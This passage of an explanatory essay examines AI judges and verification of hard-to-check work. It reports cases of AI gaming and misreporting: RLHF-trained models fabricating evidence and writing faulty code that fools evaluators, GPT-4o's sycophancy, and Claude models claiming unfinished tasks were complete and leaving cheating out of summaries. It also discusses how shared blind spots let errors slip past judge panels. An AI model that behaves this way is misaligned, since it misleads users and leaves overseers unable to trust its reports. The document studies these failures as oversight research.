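| GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |

Leaving out the undecided pairs and averaging over three training runs, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90.3% of the time. (Those percentages make GPT-5.6-luna look more decided than it was, because it had no stable preference on nearly half the pairs.)

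Training had made the answers more complete but less focused. The judges had instructions to consider, in this order, whether an answer addressed the question, suited the person asking, was accurate and avoided unnecessary length. The researchers' explanation is that DeepSeek treated the extra completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

DeepSeek's verdict also depended on the question. When asked separately whether each answer contained only helpful material, without repetition, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers and 35–42% of the untrained model's, even though it preferred the trained model's answers overall. So a developer would learn little from knowing only that an AI judge prefers the new model, without knowing which judge it was and what it was asked to decide.

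Neither judge has necessarily made a factual mistake. A researcher compiling a survey may want every relevant result, while a student may want two clear paragraphs. If informed readers disagree about how to balance completeness against length, a more accurate judge won't resolve the disagreement. But a developer who uses one of these judges to give rewards will adopt its preference, probably without noticing.

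### When the judge's verdict becomes the reward

A litigant can't submit thousands of versions of an argument to the same judge and get a score for each, but a model trained against an AI judge can. In the medical experiments, training used 64 questions per step and eight answers per question for 300 steps, which makes 153,600 scored answers. If the AI judge consistently overrates one kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. The judge may still score ordinary answers accurately, but training now produces answers unlike those.

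The model can then earn better verdicts without doing better work, so the judge no longer meets the condition of independence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect this kind of conflict whenever a system's reward differs from what people want. They call such systems "weakly strategic", because actions that score well can reduce value for people even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval will concentrate errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. To take an invented example, suppose a model makes 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and a judge catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often the judge catches it, 9 obvious and 8 subtle mistakes remain. The judge now catches 57% of the mistakes, down from 83%, but misses 7 instead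 of 17. The model has improved, although its remaining mistakes are harder to find.

Now suppose that 40 of the obvious mistakes turn into subtle ones instead of disappearing, because the model learns to defend wrong answers better. There are then 48 subtle mistakes, and the judge misses about 39 mistakes in all. The outcome depends on how often training corrects a mistake and how often it only makes the mistake more convincing, which we can't tell from a judge's accuracy before training.

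The medical experiments provide some evidence that a trained model's answers get past judges similar to the one that gave the rewards. A Doubao model gave the rewards, and a different Doubao model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then marked the same answers against the clinicians' held-out criteria. The share of criteria on which the Doubao judge passed an answer and DeepSeek failed it rose from 27.5% before training to 44–46% after. DeepSeek may have been wrong in some cases, but a difference in general leniency wouldn't by itself explain why the gap grew. The Doubao judge also seems to have been more favourable to long answers, which training had made more common.

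Giving one mark for the whole checklist reduced the damage to medical answers. The 4-billion-parameter model recovered nearly 40% of the appropriateness it had lost under the weighted sum, and the 8-billion-parameter model recovered more than half. This is encouraging for judges that consider an answer as a whole, although this judge still read the checklist. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on marks given without any list, it did worse than the models they trained with lists, at least when scored against HealthBench's own checklists.

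The researchers also added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.7 to 44.1 with whole-list scoring. Coverage under the weighted sum didn't fall.

A closer look at the verdicts made this seem less like good judgment. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on the new criterion. It failed 82% when the researchers added checklist terms to those answers, but only 57% when they instead deleted the most important sentence. DeepSeek reviewed a sample of the original answers that had failed and considered about half of those failures unjustified. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging long answers, which happened to help here but could do harm where a good answer needs to be long.

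### Human evaluators who were misled

Models trained to win people's approval can also fool those who judge answers as a whole. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on tasks with known answers. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward usually comes from a program that imitates people's verdicts.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run their own tests.

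Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. Evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with a reward designed for the reading task, and their approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Wen and colleagues also tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers had planted in a model, but it did no better than chance at detecting the flaws in these trained models.

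The reading result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training code may explain much of it. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The program that gave the rewards received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing.

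Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading rewards with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts don't explain all of the original result. They didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had shortened only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

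Wen and colleagues reply that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts in this way. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward program to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Their critics answer that Wen and colleagues never mentioned this in the paper and presented the setup as ordinary training. The critics don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

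In the corrected experiment, being right was a good way to earn the reward, which is encouraging for tasks that a model can learn to do properly. Some fuzzy tasks may be more like the faulty version. If a memo predicts how closing a library will affect reading habits in three years, neither the model nor the judge can look up the answer. Training can improve the memo's argument without improving its prediction.

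OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds evidence from a product that millions of people used. It describes a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

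OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the release the wrong decision.

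Both the users and the expert testers judged the model as a whole. The users' approval had become part of the reward, while the testers applied a standard the model hadn't been optimised to meet. The testers noticed something was wrong but couldn't say what, which made it easier to overrule them.

### Work that looks finished

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is optimistic about current models despite his team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. One reason is that the models improved considerably that year on automated audits, which rely on an AI judge. He calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He also points out that people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

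Ryan Greenblatt gives a less favourable account of similar models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. In his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often left difficult tasks unfinished, claimed to have completed them and played down the problems. He thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check.

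Greenblatt found that using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but that the first copy's description of its work could mislead the reviewer. Runs that cheated sometimes got better reviews than honest ones, because they appeared to have achieved more. He once asked a model to merge several approaches to a task, and its summary didn't make clear that one of them was cheating, though the model said so immediately when he asked about cheating. Another model showed him a dataset in which the questions revealed part of the answer, but mentioned the fault only when he asked whether it noticed any issues.

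These cases suggest that a model can sometimes recognise a fault but miss or omit it because nothing in the request made it look for faults or report them. Asking a judge directly about cheating or omissions may therefore work better than asking how good the work is. Greenblatt got better reviews when he named the kind of cheating to look for, which is a step back towards a checklist. Even then, a persuasive description sometimes convinced a reviewer that had been warned about the trick it contained.

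Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own use and isn't a measurement. He says he gives models unusually long and difficult tasks with little supervision. That may partly explain why his impression differs from Anthropic's, though he also suspects the company has fitted its models too closely to its own measures. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He still thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may not be much easier than doing the work.

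### Checking the judge

One precaution is to use several judges from different companies. In medicine, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order on the clinicians' criteria, even though GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores. This agreement is reassuring, but a panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of faults independently, only 0.8% of faults will get past all three. If none of them can detect 10% of faults, and their other mistakes are independent, the panel will miss about 10%, and adding a fourth judge with the same blind spot will hardly change that.

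Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems are likely to share many mistakes because they share weights, training data or a reward model. Human reviewers share biases too. The paper doesn't measure how often different companies' judges miss the same faults. Training against the whole panel will tend to make these shared misses more common, because an answer that fools every judge gets a higher reward than one that fools only one.

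The GPT-4o episode suggests that human spot checks can catch faults that the measurements miss. The reviewers need enough time, and somebody needs the authority to act on a vague complaint. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases based on such judgments even when the user tests look good. Spot checks can still miss errors in AI work, because some are unlike the mistakes people usually make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the AI system being tested. A reviewer who had only checked human colleagues' work might not think to look at the file name.

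Held-out criteria can show whether optimising against a judge has gone too far. Developers can then limit the optimisation, for example with a penalty that grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from the original model's. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty kept medical appropriateness at 49.3, compared with 26.0 without it, but lost about two thirds of the gain in coverage. Combining a milder penalty with grouped criteria worked better, keeping appropriateness at 48.0 and about 70% of the gain. Developers can find such a compromise only by using criteria that the rewards don't already reflect. The extra criterion about suiting the person asking was so similar to the clinicians' criteria that the researchers didn't count it as part of their own method.

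Using held-out criteria to choose between models also applies some optimisation pressure, even if no model trains on those criteria. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest held-out score. That version may be the best, or it may have benefited most from the judge's mistakes. Scoring it again with new criteria and a different judge would help show which.

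Delayed outcomes are the closest substitute for what a court learns by hearing a case after the event. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who presses thumbs-up straight after reading advice can't yet know whether it was good. A rating a month later might be more informative, but the person would have to remember the advice and separate its effects from everything else that happened.

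OpenAI recognised the problem within days because the model had so many users and its flattery was easy to see. It could also restore the old version in about a day, whereas a city can't reopen a library that easily. Bowkis and colleagues warn that, with advanced AI, waiting for outcomes could mean deploying a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

Developers can first test a judge on questions whose answers someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends, or tasks that an expert can check easily but a non-expert can't. The city could also test a judge on past library decisions, as it could test a checklist, provided the judge's training data never included the results.

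## What can a verifier establish when informed people disagree about success?

To test an AI judge on past library decisions, a city has to know which of those decisions were right. Its own experts may still disagree about that years later. Better evidence would end some of their disagreements, but others would continue because the experts care about different things, and a more accurate judge can't settle those.

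### Disagreement about facts and about what matters

Suppose closing a branch saves £120,000 a year, and everyone agrees that it succeeds if the saving outweighs the harm to readers. Let n be the number of people who stop using libraries, and v the yearly value, in pounds, that an evaluator puts on each person's loss. The closure succeeds if

120,000 > n × v.

The treasurer and the librarian both set v, the harm for each person who stops, at £200, but he expects 300 people to stop and she expects 900. He therefore puts the harm at £60,000 and calls the closure a success, while she puts it at £180,000 and calls it a failure. If a reliable survey finds that 500 people have stopped, both put the harm at £100,000, and she too calls the closure a success.

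A councillor who sets v at £300 accepts the survey but puts the harm at £150,000, so she still calls the closure a failure. A better survey won't change her v, but it could still end the argument about this branch. If it showed that fewer than 400 people had stopped, she would call the closure a success too.

The city can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking each evaluator, before the survey, what they would conclude if 300, 500 or 900 people stopped. If their answers match at every number, they disagree only about the facts. Real disputes are harder to classify because the value of a library visit depends partly on facts, such as whether it keeps older people from being lonely.

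### How often experts agree

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on realistic work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and sales forecasts. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had people from the relevant occupation compare AI work with a human expert's, without telling them which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each grader's verdict counted as 1 if they preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and ½ for a tie. The agreement between two graders who gave scores H₁ and H₂ was

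1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Average agreement was 70.8% between two human graders and 65.7% between a human and an automated grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Graders choosing at random between two pieces of work would agree 50% of the time. Both agreement rates were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. The automated grader agreed with people less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Vague instructions probably don't explain much of the disagreement, because experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified.

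Results in medicine are similar. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is more disagreement than it seems, because they chose "met" 77% of the time, and two physicians choosing it at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases. The paper also cites HealthBench's own finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and models.

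Differences in how strict physicians are account for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case, on how a particular physician responds to it, and on chance.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%, which is plausible because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty. Better information would therefore remove some disagreement, but these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in it.

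Much of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians judging inconsistently rather than from disputes about facts or values. No physician in the data marked the same case twice, so the amount can't be measured from it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging several verdicts reduces this kind of error.

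Averaging expert judgments doesn't help when the experts want different things. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies. One clinician might want a chatbot to send a distressed user to emergency services at once, and another to keep the user talking. A reply halfway between the two could be worse by both clinicians' standards.

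Agreement also depends on how many categories the judges choose from. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), annotators recorded whether an AI model had maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned a claim after a user disagreed with it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts scored 0.54, and a human and an AI judge scored 0.52. Merging the four categories into two raised agreement to 0.67. Using coarser categories is an easy way to get agreement, but it gives less information about each answer.

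### What agreement figures say about a single verdict

An average agreement of 70.8% between experts could come from very different situations. Ignoring ties, each comparison might have a favourite that 82% of experts prefer. A panel of nine independent experts would then pick the favourite about 99% of the time, and its choice could fairly be called the profession's view. Or all experts might agree on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 58%. A larger panel would only measure those even splits more precisely. Telling these situations apart requires many verdicts on the same comparison.

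Average results remain meaningful even when informed people disagree about individual cases. In GDPval, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure measures how often experts rate the work that highly, which doesn't require every verdict to be correct.

Agreeing with experts as often as they agree with one another is also weak evidence that an AI judge has good judgment. Suppose 60% of experts would accept a memo and 40% would reject it. Two experts picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random expert 60% of the time, even if it knows nothing the experts don't. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where the annotators used a detailed coding scheme, human experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with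 the AI annotator 95.7% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas think a similar result in medicine probably reflects the AI judges' greater consistency rather than better judgment.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Developers usually test an AI judge by collecting human ratings, taking the most common one as correct and counting how often the judge gives it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when one person could reasonably give more than one rating, which they call *rating indeterminacy*. This can happen when the instructions leave out context or when a key word such as "toxic" is poorly defined.

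Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, where the rater has to pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, every option the rater finds reasonable. Forced choice can favour the wrong judge, as this invented example shows. People rate one online comment as toxic or not toxic, and two AI judges rate it many times.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Says "toxic" when forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
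|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A and people agree exactly on which ratings are reasonable for the comment. But when both ratings seem reasonable, people choose "not toxic" and Judge A chooses "toxic". Judge A therefore looks poor when everyone must choose a single rating, while Judge B looks perfect. If a website removes any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, only Judge A makes the right decision.

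Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected using forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), includes a case study of toxic comments that shows how a ranking of judges can reverse. The dataset combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers tried several assumptions about the unknown share of people who gave that answer but would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same keep-or-remove decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet matched people on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. Ranking the judges by agreement with the most common rating put Sonnet first in every case.

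They also prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task has an option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable would meet this condition. In their simulations, one rating per item on a task with all the options was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item on a task missing some.

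Response sets help when a person finds two answers reasonable. When people each find only their own answer reasonable, response sets show that a dispute exists but don't settle it. Somebody also has to choose the cutoff, which Guerdan and colleagues call a policy decision. For example, a website that removed only comments that at least 80% of people could reasonably call toxic would leave up the comment shown in the table.

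### Every criterion passes and the outcome fails

Even when every evaluator is clear and consistent, combining their verdicts can produce a contradiction. Suppose a library closure succeeds only if it saves enough money and leaves readers well enough served. Three evaluators judge it:

| | Saves enough | Readers well served | Success (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Librarian | Yes | No | No |
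| Treasurer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each of the two criteria, a majority says the closure meets it. Everyone agrees that meeting both is success, yet a majority says the closure failed. This is the *discursive dilemma*. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) recounts that legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable.

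Replacing majority voting with something cleverer won't remove the problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following for linked questions like these:

- accept any combination of consistent individual verdicts;
- give every evaluator an equal say;
- decide each question by the same rule, looking only at the verdicts on that question;
- always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

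Courts and committees usually resolve this by not voting on every question. Under the *premise-based* procedure, they vote on each criterion and derive the overall result, so the closure passes. Under the *conclusion-based* procedure, they vote only on the overall result, so it fails. When success requires meeting every criterion, the premise-based procedure is more lenient, because anything that passes a vote on the conclusion also passes on each criterion, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out. For example, if five evaluators each think a different one of five criteria is unmet, every criterion passes by four votes to one, even though all five think the outcome failed. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the premise-based procedure is stricter.

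A panel can take a majority vote on each item of a checklist, which is premise-based, or vote directly on whether the memo is good, which is conclusion-based. A developer's choice between a checklist and holistic judging may therefore affect which outcomes pass, even if no evaluator changes their mind.

If there is a true answer to whether each criterion is met, the developer can compare the two procedures' error rates. Suppose three independent evaluators each judge each criterion correctly 70% of the time. The premise-based procedure accepts 61% of outcomes that meet both criteria, and the conclusion-based one accepts just under half. They accept 17% and 11%, respectively, of outcomes that meet only one. The choice then depends on whether it is worse to reject a good outcome or accept a bad one. But if the evaluators disagree about what counts as being served well enough, there may be no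 true answer to count errors against.

A vote on the conclusion leaves the group with no shared reasons. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that this may be good enough in law but not in general. A council that rejects the closure this way can't tell its staff what to fix. A vote on the criteria supplies reasons but rewards tactical voting. For example, the librarian could block the closure by claiming that it doesn't save enough, even though she doesn't believe this.

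Adding up points seems to avoid the contradiction by changing the standard from "both are required" to "more of either is better". If each "yes" earns one point, the closure averages 1.33 points out of 2, whether the city adds up each evaluator's points first or averages each criterion first. The councillor may accept the new standard while the librarian doesn't. The city must also choose a pass mark, and the closure passes at 60% but fails at 70%. The evaluators' verdicts don't determine which weights or pass mark to use.

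### Reporting the spread of verdicts

The city could publish the disagreement instead of resolving it, for example by reporting that six of ten evaluators accepted a memo and explaining why the others didn't. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to understand rather than an error to remove from the data. Publishing the disagreement would also help people distinguish an AI judge that got a fact wrong from one that sided with a minority of experts.

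Anyone can check the vote count, who the evaluators were, what facts they had and whether they would give the same verdict again. But the spread of votes doesn't determine whether the city should close the branch. If a developer uses the spread to train a model, six votes out of ten become a reward of 0.6, which is again a weighted vote.

Measuring how far experts disagree takes many evaluators. If six out of ten approve an answer, that is compatible with anything from about 26% to 88% support among similar evaluators. In HealthBench, only two physicians judged 94% of cases, so most disagreements were one against one. AI models may help to find the cases that need more people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that AI models labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided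 the models. Borgohain and Mariathas had much less success using features such as length and wording to predict which medical cases would divide physicians.

### Accepting only what passes every serious standard

If a closure succeeds by the treasurer's, the librarian's and the councillor's standards, the city doesn't have to decide whose standard is right. When each standard is exact, a clerk can check the result against all of them, and checking a result is still easier than finding one.

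Many proposals will fail. If five standards each pass 70% of proposals, and passing one doesn't change the odds of passing another, only about 17% pass all five. In the job-training example, neither programme satisfies both officials. If every proposal fails, the branch stays open, so the city should apply the same test to doing nothing.

Someone also has to decide which standards are serious. If the city includes the standard of a person who would never accept any closure, no closure can pass. If the city leaves it out, that person has a fair complaint. A verifier can confirm that a proposal passed every standard on the list, but not that the list was fair.

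### Choosing or weighting the evaluators

A city can give more votes to people it trusts. In the table of three evaluators, giving the councillor three votes turns a 2–1 verdict against the closure into a 3–2 verdict in favour, although nobody has learned anything new.

This is reasonable for factual questions. If the librarian has forecast the effects of earlier closures better than the treasurer, her estimate of n deserves more weight, and anyone can check her record. The record gives her no special authority over v. A verifier can also check qualifications, conflicts of interest and consistency, but not whether her values should count for more.

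Selecting evaluators more carefully may not reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who marked cases in their own specialty didn't disagree noticeably less, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty, so this is a weak test. A developer could get much higher agreement by keeping only evaluators who agree with one another, but that would hide the dispute.

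### Leaving the standard to a court, regulator or vote

The council could also vote on how much weight to give readers, or a regulator could set a minimum level of library service. Either decision would give the verifier a definite standard to apply. An auditor can check whether the council gave proper notice and acted within its powers, whether everyone who voted was entitled to, and whether the service left after the closure meets any minimum the regulator set.

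The decision doesn't make the standard right. The philosopher Richard Wollheim pointed out in 1962 that a democrat can believe one policy ought to be enacted because it is better, and also that its rival ought to be enacted because the majority chose it. A councillor who loses the vote may accept the closure and still think it a mistake. An AI judge that applies the council's standard can report that a closure complies with it, which is a narrower claim than saying the closure was a success.

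Procedures are slow and can produce unfair results. People may dispute the procedure itself, and those being judged can lobby the people who run it. A court or council also has to choose between voting on criteria and voting on conclusions. It can't rule on each of the hundreds of thousands of answers in a training run, so it would have to set a standard in advance, hear appeals and revise the standard when new cases reveal gaps.

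An auditor can check whether the city is consistent, whichever of these responses it chooses. If the council closes one branch because only 500 people use it, but keeps open another that costs the same and has 300 users, the auditor can ask why without judging what a library is worth.
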